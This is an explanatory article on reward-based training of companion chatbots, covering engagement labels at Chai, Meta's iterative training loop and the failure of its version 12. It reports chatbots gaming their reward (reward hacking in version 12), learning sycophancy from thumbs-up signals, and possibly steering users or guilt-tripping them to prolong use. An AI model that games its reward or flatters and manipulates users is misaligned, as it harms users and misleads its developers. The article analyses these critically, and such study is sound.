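# Reinforcement learning for immersion and emotional appeal in companion chatbots

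## What is a companion chatbot, and how is one trained with rewards?

A companion chatbot is a chatbot designed or used mainly for friendship, romance, emotional support or role-play. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it is given, which the developer has trained or instructed to speak as a particular character. A companion has a persistent character and a continuing relationship with the user, and it remembers earlier conversations (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*), whereas a session with a general assistant ends after it answers a question. Developers often train the underlying model with a reward, a numerical score that is higher for replies that users or paid judges are likely to prefer. Much of the dispute over companion chatbots is about what that score measures.

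### The products and their users

Replika, made by the company Luka, gives each user a single companion with a customisable avatar. On Character.AI and Chai, users write and share characters, and a character model (a language model trained to speak as a given persona) plays whichever one a person opens. Meta offers a similar service in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains the models behind it. Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, both from the Shanghai company MiniMax, are closer to games. After a Beijing Daily reporter had exchanged a little over ten turns with a new Xingye character, a notice appeared about newly recorded "secrets", which cost 400 diamonds (about 4 yuan) to read (*“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地*, 2026).

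Some people also use general assistants as companions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not designed for this, and their makers describe such use as rare, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*. Users can still become deeply attached. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) draws on conversations with ChatGPT users who were mourning the change in their companions when OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, because the newer models did not talk the same way.

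The best usage figures for a dedicated app come from Character.AI's bankruptcy case. In October 2026 its chief executive, Colin Adams, swore to a US court that the service had about 12 million monthly users and that active users spent an average of about 120 minutes a day on it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, points out that the filing doesn't specify whether those figures date from before the company began removing under-18s from open-ended chat in October 2025. Advertising brought in close to half of the company's 5.3 million dollars of revenue in August 2026, so the company earned money directly from the time users spent in the app, though it was still losing 8 to 9 million dollars a month. A buyer has since won the platform at auction and plans to keep it running. As of 2 December 2026 the sale still needed court approval, and a hearing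 was set for 7 and 8 December. The Character.AI Team (2026), in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, said that no accounts of under-18 users would transfer.

Huxiu's *拿什么养活AI 伴侣？* (2026) reports that Talkie and Xingye together have about 20 million monthly users. MiniMax reported 27.6 million for the first nine months of 2025, but that figure covers all its consumer products, including a video generator. About 1.39 million people paid for something on the two companion apps in that period, according to Beijing Daily. The Chinese general assistants Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had all shut down their character features by 15 July 2026, when new national rules on human-like AI took effect. Some of their users went looking for dedicated companion apps.

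Perhaps one American teenager in six or eight turns to a chatbot for support, and far more have played with a companion character. Robb and Mann's 2025 survey, cited in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found that 72% of US teens had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which surveyed Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, only 12% said they had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. A Rithm Project survey, reported in Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026), put "personal and relational support" at 18%. These figures can all be right, because trying a companion app takes much less commitment than confiding in one.

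In a nationally representative survey of 1,211 young people, nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds, and more than a third of 9-year-olds, had used an AI chatbot or companion (Youth AI Safety Institute, *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, 2026). That question covered both homework help and companionship. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 young people around the world and asked specifically about companions. 33% said they had one, and about 93% reported at least one strong in-person friendship, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), which quotes a 404 Media report.

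One in ten American adults use chatbots for emotional support, and among those under 30 the share is one in five, according to a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey reported in *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*.

### From text predictor to character

Developers first pretrain the model on trillions of words or word fragments, adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each fragment from the ones before it. The pretrained model can continue a love letter or a tax form equally well, but it has no consistent manner of its own. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on example conversations, each with a character description and a good reply, so that it produces similar replies.

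Writing good examples is slow, and it is easier to say which of two replies is better than to write the best one. So the next step uses comparisons. An annotator sees a conversation and two candidate replies and picks one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, a second language model that outputs a single number for how good a reply is. The usual recipe, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Nie and colleagues write the training loss for Meta's version as

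$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the model's input (the system prompt, the character's instructions and the conversation so far), $y_c$ is the reply the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model's score, where $\theta$ is the reward model's weights. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into the predicted probability that the annotator prefers $y_c$. If the two replies score the same, this probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. Training lowers the loss, which raises the scores of chosen replies and lowers those of rejected ones. The formula doesn't define what makes a reply better. If annotators are told to choose the more engaging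 reply, the reward model learns to predict how engaging a reply is.

Developers can use a finished reward model without training the chatbot further. In best-of-N selection, the system samples N replies, scores them all and sends the user the highest-scoring one. This takes N times as much computation per message. A variant called rejection sampling uses the highest-scoring replies as new examples for supervised fine-tuning, so that the chatbot learns to write such replies on the first attempt.

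### The objective

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the weights so that the chatbot's replies score higher on average. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the chatbot in training, which researchers call the policy, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that it gives reply $y$ in conversation $x$. $D$ is the collection of conversations used for training, $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the chatbot from before this stage, normally the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new chatbot has moved from that copy. It is the average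 of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$ over the new chatbot's replies, and it equals zero only when the two behave identically. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

The penalty is there because a reward model is only reliable on replies that resemble the ones it learned from. If training pushes hard enough for a higher reward, the chatbot will produce odd replies that score well without being good. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

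The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$, the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible replies, simply makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, fix a conversation $x$ and put the reward inside the logarithm. The quantity to maximise becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the first can never be negative, so the best possible policy is the one that makes it zero, $\pi^*$ itself.

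The ideal chatbot multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward. Suppose that when a user says goodnight, the reference model wishes them goodnight 90% of the time and replies with a cliffhanger 10% of the time, and that the reward model scores the cliffhanger one point higher. The cliffhanger's share rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$ and to 86% with $\beta = 0.25$. A modest preference in the reward, combined with a weak penalty (a small $\beta$), therefore turns an occasional reply into the usual one. A reply that has zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its score.

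Training only approximates this optimum, and methods differ in how they do so. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which OpenAI published in 2017, has the chatbot write replies to stored conversations and compares each reply's reward with the prediction of another network, the value model. Replies that beat the prediction become more probable and those that fall short become less so. PPO also caps how much any one update can gain by changing a reply's probability. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no value model. It samples a group of replies to the same conversation and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If four replies score 1, 2, 2 and 3, training makes the reply that scored 3 more probable and the one that scored 1 less probable.

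DPO (direct preference optimisation) also skips the separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the $Z(x)$ terms, because both replies belong to the same conversation. The resulting loss contains only the chatbot's probabilities and the reference model's, so a developer can train directly on the annotators' choices. Companies combine these methods. Meta, for example, used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in one pipeline.

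### What the reward can stand for

The same mathematics applies whatever $r$ measures. For a companion chatbot, $r$ could measure at least four things, and one scene shows how they differ. A user is deep in a fantasy story at one in the morning and types that they have work at seven.

A reward for momentary approval, such as a thumbs-up, favours whatever pleases the user on reading, perhaps a compliment on how well they played the last scene. A reward for engagement, meaning how much people use the product as measured by replies, session length, active days or return visits, favours a cliffhanger. An annotator judging the quality of the fiction by its consistency and plot movement might prefer a quiet closing scene, or might prefer the cliffhanger if the story had built up to it. Late at night, the user's longer-term interests probably favour sleep. But if the user has thought about it and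 likes staying up with a good story now and then, a chatbot that keeps telling them to go to bed is not serving them. Their reflective preference, meaning what they endorse after considering their own use, is some guide to their interests, but click data does not record it.

The four measures often agree. A dull reply that forgets the character's name does badly on all of them, so fixing it improves all four. But some are easier for a company to collect than others. Every message provides free data on approval and engagement, and the company can pay annotators to judge the fiction. Effects on a person's longer-term interests appear over weeks, if at all, and are hard to trace to any single reply.

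### Attachment, reliance and dependence

We can learn little about what a chatbot means to someone from heavy use alone. In a US and UK survey described by Axios, nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds reported some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Emotional bonds were most common among 25- to 34-year-olds, but fewer than 10% of them said they felt one.

Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot. Psychologists call such a bond parasocial when the other party does not reciprocate as a person would, a term first used for viewers' feelings for television presenters. Reliance is the habit of turning to the chatbot for something, such as advice or calming down after work, and a person can rely on a chatbot without feeling anything for it. Emotional dependence is relying on the chatbot for emotional needs so much that it displaces other support or causes distress when the chatbot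 is unavailable.

Two of the people Jones interviewed show why attachment is hard to distinguish from dependence. Chris Smith, a trucking manager in Oklahoma, once took his ChatGPT companion on a Valentine's date. He still talks to it, but he says it has made him a better partner to his human girlfriend, with whom he was spending the next Valentine's Day. He is attached to the companion and relies on it somewhat, but by his account it hasn't displaced anything. Abbey, who considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion, was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from fifteen hours a day to eight. Fifteen hours leaves little time for anyone else, which looks like dependence. Yet she also says the conversations helped her get over an abusive relationship and are preparing her for another relationship with a person. Grief at losing a companion doesn't establish dependence, since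 people also grieve for friends they never depended on.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi.AI, told Axios that it remains the hardest problem in the field. Role-play complicates it because flattery can be part of a character. A chatbot playing a courtier can flatter the queen without being sycophantic, but it is sycophantic if it also agrees when the user asks in earnest whether to quit their medication. Manipulation is influencing a person by bypassing or exploiting their judgement rather than informing it. For example, a character who claims to be hurt that the user is leaving may be trying to make the user feel guilty, whereas one who mentions that the story has another chapter is giving information.

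### How much companies disclose

Many companies that make companion chatbots do not publish the rewards they use in training. Nie and colleagues, writing from Meta, call the development of conversational models "largely opaque". Chu and colleagues observe that platforms rarely disclose what they reward, and that reward signals often fail to predict how a deployed system behaves.

Chu and colleagues tried to infer rewards from chatbots' behaviour. They took about 47,000 turns of conversation with Character.AI, Replika and GPT-4.1, sorted the users' messages by the kind of vulnerability they showed and the chatbots' replies by the kind of response, and computed the reward that would best explain the pattern. They call the result of this method, inverse reinforcement learning, an effective reward, and say that the method cannot recover the training objective. For instance, Replika's replies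 leaned towards follow-up questions, which could result from a reward for keeping people talking, a line in the system prompt, or fine-tuning examples written by someone who thought questions were kind. The Character.AI estimates also average over many user-written personas.

For the rewards themselves, then, the detailed public record rests on a few disclosures, chiefly from Chai and Meta.

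## How do companies turn user behaviour into a training signal?

When someone replies to a chatbot, asks it for a different answer or closes the app, the company gets a free record of that action. To train on these records, the company needs a rule that turns each action into a label on a particular reply. Chai published such a rule in March 2023. Three years later, Meta published a much fuller account, which includes a version that failed and its engineers' reasons for not using some user signals as direct rewards.

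### Chai's labels

Chai's users talk to characters written as friends, mentors or fictional figures. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) wanted a reward model that could estimate how engaging those characters' replies were. They wanted to avoid having annotators rank tens of thousands of replies, partly because of the cost and partly because they doubted that annotators could judge engagement well. In a blog post, Chai Research called manual labels for this purpose "inaccurate and biased".

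Chai measured engagement in four ways. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages a user sends in a session. The retry rate is the share of replies that users asked the chatbot to regenerate at least once. Star ratings run from one to four, and the app requests them for 5% of replies. Retention, which Chai most wanted to raise, is the share of new users who are still active a set number of days, usually thirty, after their first conversation. Measuring retention takes a month, and each test group has to stay with one chatbot throughout, even if it is a bad one. Chai therefore used conversation length for most comparisons and ran retention tests only on reward models that had beaten the previous best.

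To train a reward model, Chai had to reduce these measures to a yes-or-no label on a single reply. The main rule counts the user messages that come afterwards. In a conversation with $N$ replies, reply $i$ gets the label

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le N-K \\ 0 & \text{if } i > N-K \end{cases}$$

where $K$ is the number of further user messages needed for a reply to count as engaging. If a conversation has six replies and $K=2$, the first four count as engaging and the last two do not. With $K=1$, only the final reply counts as a failure. Chai also tried labelling a reply 0 if the user retried it, or if the user's star rating fell below a threshold.

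The conversation-length rule does not account for why a conversation ended. A user who leaves because their bus has arrived produces the same label as a user who leaves because they are bored. Such coincidences mostly average out over millions of conversations because they follow good and bad replies alike, but causes that depend on what the chatbot wrote, such as a well-timed goodbye, do not.

Chai was serving about 70 million replies a day. Chai Research counted 14 million retries and 6 million conversation endings daily, but only 700,000 star ratings.

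The reward models were versions of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with an added output that estimates the probability that a reply should be labelled 1. The smallest had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot whose replies it scored. That chatbot was GPT-J, an open model that Chai had fine-tuned on novels because fine-tuning on ordinary conversations made it bland. For each user message, the app used best-of-N selection with four candidate replies.

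This changed none of the chatbot's weights, so if Chai had switched the reward model off, the chatbot would have immediately returned to its old behaviour. Choosing among four candidates also limits how far the behaviour can move, because no reply can become more than four times as likely as before. For example, the chatbot from the previous section ends a goodnight scene with a cliffhanger 10% of the time. If the reward model always scores the cliffhanger highest, best-of-4 selection raises that to only 34%, the chance that at least one of the four candidates contains it. Irvine and colleagues described their method as a first step towards PPO, which would change the weights.

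### Longer conversations and returning users

More data made the reward model much more effective. Irvine and colleagues increased its training set from 62,000 labelled replies to 24 million, and each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. With the largest training set, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model. Making the reward model ten times bigger added only 5 points. More user data therefore helped more than a larger model, which favours companies that already have many users.

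Sampling more candidates made conversations longer still, by a further 7% with eight candidates and about 14% with sixteen, but the extra computation is expensive and can slow the app. When Chai deliberately delayed replies by one second, conversations became 3% shorter. Chai kept four candidates as a compromise.

The paper's main results are conversations up to 70% longer and retention up by more than 30%. A thirty-day test of three reward models, each on its own group of new users, complicates the abstract's claim that longer conversations translate into better retention. The figures are changes relative to having no reward model.

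| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. The one trained to avoid retries barely lengthened them but improved retention twice as much. Users may have more reason to return next month to a chatbot that rarely writes a bad reply than to one that keeps them typing tonight. But the retry rate fell by about 8% under all three reward models, so fewer retries alone can't explain the difference. The margins of error on the two best retention figures, about 4.5 points each, also overlap, so adding the continuation label may not have improved on the retry label.

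The star ratings also suggest that bad replies affect conversation length more than excellent ones do. About 84% of ratings were four stars. A reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, ±2.5), while one trained to predict at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%.

All these results are relative. If 100 of every 1,000 newcomers would otherwise have been active on day thirty, a 30% increase makes it 130. Irvine and colleagues treat the extra thirty as evidence that the chatbot is more entertaining, because they assume that people who find its replies captivating will talk for longer and come back. That is probably true for many users, but the test could not distinguish them from people who regretted coming back.

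### What Chai has done since

In its blog post about the 2023 experiments, Chai Research promised a follow-up on using reinforcement learning to match best-of-N selection while generating only one reply per message, which would save the cost of the extra candidates. On its website, the company describes its language models as "optimized for entertainment" and says it has collected more than 4 billion messages between users and chatbots.

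The company published a test of a different idea in January 2024. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) sent each user message to one of three small models picked at random, each of which used reward-model selection. Each model received the other two models' earlier replies as context and continued in a similar vein, so the user experienced a single character with a mixture of their strengths. In a thirty-day test on Chai's users, the mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both engagement and retention. Lu and colleagues defined engagement as the average time spent per visiting user and called it their main objective, reasoning that good conversations keep people captivated for longer.

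By January 2025, Chai preferred to evaluate its models by user vote. Its founder, William Beauchamp, told the podcast Latent Space that Chai shows users two replies from different models, asks which is better, and uses the answers to compute an Elo rating, as in chess. About 5,000 replies are enough to rank a new model. "The humans know what they want," he said, and he thought other evaluations moved developers further from the real problem. But he also saw a weakness in the votes. He said he could make any language model 20% funnier just by training it to swear, and he wondered whether such a gain was only superficial. At the time, users spent an average of about 90 minutes with the chatbots.

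The scale of training has also grown. Chai Research's *AI Post Training*, which was on the company's website in November 2026, announced a tenfold increase in computation for reinforcement learning, using GRPO and two related methods on DeepSeek V4 Pro. That model has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 250 times as many as the 2023 chatbot.

### Meta's improvement loop

Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions of Meta's character model, seven from before its public launch in July 2024 and eight from after it. Their stated goal is to raise engagement, but they cannot train on it directly because no formula connects a small change in the model's weights to how many people will chat with it next week. They can measure engagement only after deploying a model. So they built reward models to predict how engaging a reply is, trained the chatbot to score well on them, deployed it, and collected new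 conversations for the next round.

Unlike Chai, Meta took its main reward from annotators. The annotators read a character's description and a conversation, or chatted with the character themselves, and chose the more engaging of two replies. They also flagged stock phrases and refusals of harmless requests, and rewrote poor replies. In separate sessions, they mildly provoked the character to see whether it kept to its description. Before training, engineers filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count so that the reward model wouldn't just learn to favour longer replies.

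Even trained annotators often disagree about what is engaging. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair. The reward model matched the annotators' choice on about 71% of the pairs where all three agreed. It matched a randomly picked annotator about 60% of the time, hardly better than before training. The reward model also becomes outdated quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in live chats from that December with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Meta retrained its reward models with each new batch of data.

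Users' own behaviour played a smaller part. Meta trained user-signal models, which predict whether a user will take a particular action after a reply. It tried five actions: sending another message within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and writing feedback. It took a heart as a sign that the reply was "emotionally resonant". It kept only the models that predicted another message or a thumbs-up, and used them only to help choose examples for fine-tuning.

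Each round of training began with rejection sampling on recent user conversations, and Meta kept the top-scoring reply only if its score passed a threshold. Some candidates came from larger models that Meta never deployed, so the public chatbot could learn from replies better than its own. After fine-tuning on these examples, the engineers used DPO to make small fixes for urgent safety and style problems. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the engagement reward, first with a version of DPO that learns from the chatbot's newest replies and later with GRPO, which did slightly better in a test on users.

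The reinforcement learning works on one reply at a time. The chatbot gets a real conversation, stopped at some point, and writes the next reply, which the reward model scores. Nothing simulates what the user would say next, so it is hard for training to teach a plan that runs over many turns, such as hinting at a secret and revealing it twenty messages later. Training can still teach the chatbot to write a single hook, if annotators find hooks engaging. Nie and colleagues list better multi-turn methods among the remaining challenges. An undated blog post by other engineers, *Building and Aligning a Dialogue LLM with User Data and RL*, describes reward models that look further ahead by predicting how many more turns a conversation will have and whether the user will return the next day or week. The post calls rewards for retention experimental.

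Meta raised engagement depth by 10.6% by training on conversations with its latest model instead of older versions. Its engineers also tried prioritising conversations where replies scored poorly, since the chatbot seemed to need the most improvement there. But the reward model gave lower scores in long conversations, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic chats. The engineers then switched to conversations where the scores of different candidate replies varied most.

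### Breadth and depth

Meta judged each new version with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model for seven days while others keep the old one. Each group typically had 10% of the traffic. For $n$ users in a group,

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{Y}_i, \qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

where $\bar{Y}_i$ is the share of days on which user $i$ was active and $S_i$ is the user's total engagement over the week. An appendix gives total messages sent as an example of $S_i$.

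Suppose a group has four people. Over a week, Ana chats every day and sends 140 messages, Ben chats on three days and sends 30, Cleo chats once and sends 4, and Dev never opens the app. Breadth is 11 active days out of 28, or 39%. Depth is 174 messages divided by three active users, or 58. If Cleo had found the chatbot dull and stayed away, depth would have risen to 85, because the average would no longer include a light user, but breadth would have fallen to 36%. A rise in depth is therefore good for the company only if breadth doesn't fall. Ana also sent 80% of the messages, so a change in her habits alone could change depth substantially.

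Nie and colleagues report these results for the eight versions after launch. An asterisk marks a change whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The last two columns give the share of test conversations in which the reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
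|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (Aug 2024) | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 (Sep 2024) | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 (Sep 2024) | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 (Oct 2024) | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 (Nov 2024) | +0.1% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 (Jan 2025) | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 (Feb 2025) | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 (Mar 2025) | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

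Meta reports that both measures rose in seven of eight launches. Its appendix shows that each measure rose in seven launches, but both rose together in only six, and in four of those both changes were statistically significant. Training also wasn't responsible for every gain. Version 9 introduced images on request, which increased breadth by 1.7% in a test against a text-only chatbot, matching the version's entire gain. Version 10 began sending images unprompted, which Meta calls the main driver of that version's improvement.

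The loop clearly worked as intended, with large gains in depth for versions 11 and 13 that were well outside the margin of error. Breadth rose much less in both, so people were mostly sending more messages rather than chatting on more days. We don't know how the extra messages were distributed, so many people may have chatted a little more, or a few people a great deal more.

### The failure of version 12

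Version 12 looked like the best yet by the measure Meta was training on. In conversations from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than version 11's 70.7% of the time, above the usual range of 50% to 65%. On internal traffic, which came from testers and specialists, version 12 scored higher only 43.7% of the time. After launch, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth did not change.

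Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. Training had pushed the chatbot towards unusual replies to which the reward model, trained on user traffic, gave undeservedly high scores. This is reward hacking, and the KL penalty described in the previous section did not prevent it. They also blame too many emoji, although their appendix shows emoji in 16.7% of version 12's replies, down from 20.2% for version 10.

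Meta then decided to keep reward-model win rates below 65%, ideally at 60%, and to treat a wide gap between the user and internal figures as a warning. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to this, but version 14 won 68.1% of the time on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had also exceeded the limit and done well. The gap is a better guide in this small set, at 27 points for version 12, which failed, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. With only one failure, either rule could fit by coincidence.

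These checks detect when a reward model has stopped predicting engagement, but they would not detect a chatbot that raised engagement in ways its users regretted, because that chatbot would pass the A/B test.

### Why Meta kept user signals out of reinforcement learning

In a small study, the user-signal models for continuing and for the thumbs-up mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But when Nie and colleagues looked at what the user-signal models had learned, they found four biases that a chatbot could exploit if it were trained directly on their scores.

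Delayed feedback can distort the training signal. Suppose a user asks for a bedtime story, the character asks what it should be about, and the user answers without rating the question. The user gives a thumbs-up only after the story is finished. A model trained on such data undervalues the question and favours long replies that skip it.

Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common. The model learns that flattery predicts approval. Meta compares this with the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

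The balance of positive and negative reactions also differs by topic, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. A model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the topic alone. A chatbot trained on those predictions might score higher by steering users towards topics that get more positive reactions.

Finally, the models gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier turns. A user who loved the last nine replies will probably like the tenth, even if it is mediocre.

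After these findings and the failure of version 12, Meta used the user signals only as additional scores for ranking candidates in rejection sampling. Like Chai's best-of-4 selection, rejection sampling puts less pressure on the chatbot because it can only pick from replies that a model already writes. Some pressure remains because the chosen replies become training examples for the next version, and Meta repeated the process many times. Relying on annotators doesn't remove the incentive to keep people talking either, since Meta told them to pick the more engaging reply and kept a version's approach when engagement rose.

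A better reward model would not have solved every problem. In one experiment, the engineers removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emoji could not raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation and training amplified the habit. Meta now cleans up its training conversations as well as checking the reward. The chatbot could presumably pick up other habits the same way, such as clinginess from a character's earlier messages, though Meta did not test this.

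### What Meta monitored

Nie and colleagues tracked many properties of the replies alongside engagement, and several improved. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The share without a preachy tone rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11. Refusals of harmless requests also became rarer, but the figures are inconsistent. The main text describes a fall from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic, while the appendix gives 48.8% for version 9 and 20.4% for version 15.

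Most users would welcome these changes. Someone writing a dark fantasy does not want the villain to moralize. But the metrics can also penalize a reply that serves the user. If a character suggests sleep at one in the morning, an automated judge might well mark the reply as preachy. Meta also counted the rise in positive sentiment, from 47% of replies in version 1 to 63% in version 8, as an improvement, but an unhappy person does not always need a cheerful reply.

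For safety, automatic classifiers screen new characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Before each release, testers try to provoke harmful output, and Meta deploys only models that pass. The results table in the appendix covers all 15 versions and has rows for mathematics, coding and whether the chatbot answers in Hindi when addressed in Hindi, but none for safety violations. The paper includes no measure of emotional dependence, loneliness, sleep or well-being, although Nie and colleagues describe the product as "centered on entertainment, social connections and well-being". They also did not ask users whether they were happy with how much time they spent on it. We therefore cannot tell from the experiments whether the people who sent 19% more messages were better or worse off as a result.

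### Rewards based on one user's history

Chai and Meta's character team both trained a single reward for all users. Beauchamp defended this on Latent Space, arguing that people's tastes are so similar that dividing users into groups gains little. Another group at Meta, working with Johns Hopkins University, tested the opposite idea. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction.

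Both start with a language model that reads a user's past conversations and writes a short summary of their preferences, which the researchers call a persona. In the version with user-based rewards, the chatbot writes 64 candidate replies to a request. A reward model scores each one given the conversation $x$ and the user's persona $p_u$, and the best and worst become a training pair:

$$y^{+} = \arg\max_{n}\; r\big(y^{(n)} \mid x, p_u\big), \qquad y^{-} = \arg\min_{n}\; r\big(y^{(n)} \mid x, p_u\big)$$

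DPO then trains the chatbot to favour $y^{+}$ over $y^{-}$ when given that persona. If someone keeps asking for statistics, a reply with numbers will score higher for them than for someone who prefers stories.

In the version with user-guided rewrites, when a user complains about a poor answer, for example by asking for more detail, the chatbot revises it, and training favours the revision over the original. Such feedback is common. In WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, users retried a request with some feedback in about 27% of their messages and expressed praise in only about 1%. Written feedback is also more informative than a click because it can explain what was wrong.

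Jin and colleagues trained a small Llama model and had OpenAI's o3 judge whether its replies or ChatGPT's original ones better suited each user. The untrained model won 38% of the time. Training with a generic reward raised this to 53%, and training with user-based rewards raised it to 61%, so basing rewards on the user added about 8 points. Ten human judges also preferred the trained models to the original Llama model almost three-quarters of the time. Neither o3 nor these judges had written the conversations, so the study tested how well replies fit a summary of each user, not whether the users themselves preferred them.

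Raw user feedback was a poor training signal because some of it was harmful or contradicted what the user had asked for earlier. Without filtering, user-guided rewrites improved the model's score on the user-based tests by only 2.5 points. Using reward models to discard bad examples raised the gain to 23.4 points.

WildChat users are also unlike the typical companion user. Among 5,000 of them, 85% preferred a serious, formal tone and only 5% a casual, friendly one, although some returned to role-play with the same characters. On a companion app, the method's effect would depend on what the persona included. For the user in the middle of a fantasy story at one in the morning, a persona based on past behaviour might read "enjoys cliffhangers and long late-night sessions", and the reward model would score another cliffhanger higher. If the user had once mentioned wanting to stop by midnight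 on work nights, the persona could include that too, and the same reward model could score a closing scene higher.

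## How are immersion and emotional appeal scored?

A reward has to be a number, but developers can't directly measure immersion (a user's absorption in a conversation or story) or emotional resonance (how well a reply fits and stirs the user's feelings). They base the reward on something easier to observe, such as the user's mood, a ranking by trained judges, or the number of mistakes in the fiction.

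### Early emotion rewards

The first attempts to score these qualities used signs of the user's mood. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, computed about 30 possible rewards from people's chats with small chatbots, including the sentiment of the user's next message, signs of laughter, and whether the chatbot asked questions. When they checked which rewards were higher for replies that users had upvoted, conversation length was not among them.

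A chatbot rewarded for asking questions, without a KL penalty, asked nothing but questions. With the penalty, chatbots trained on a mix of rewards drew more laughter and positive sentiment from people than the baseline did. But testers gave the best of these chatbots a total rating of about 12, against 16 for the baseline, and marked it down most for lack of variety, so users can evidently sound cheerful in a conversation they think is poor. Among chatbots trained on a single reward, the one trained to avoid repetition got the highest total, 15.5, although its lead over most of the others was within the margin of error.

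Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CheerBots*, replaced the real user with a simulated one. After the chatbot replied, a second model wrote what the person might say next, and the reward was the change in emotional valence, or pleasantness:

$$R = V(\text{user's last message}) - V(\text{user's first message})$$

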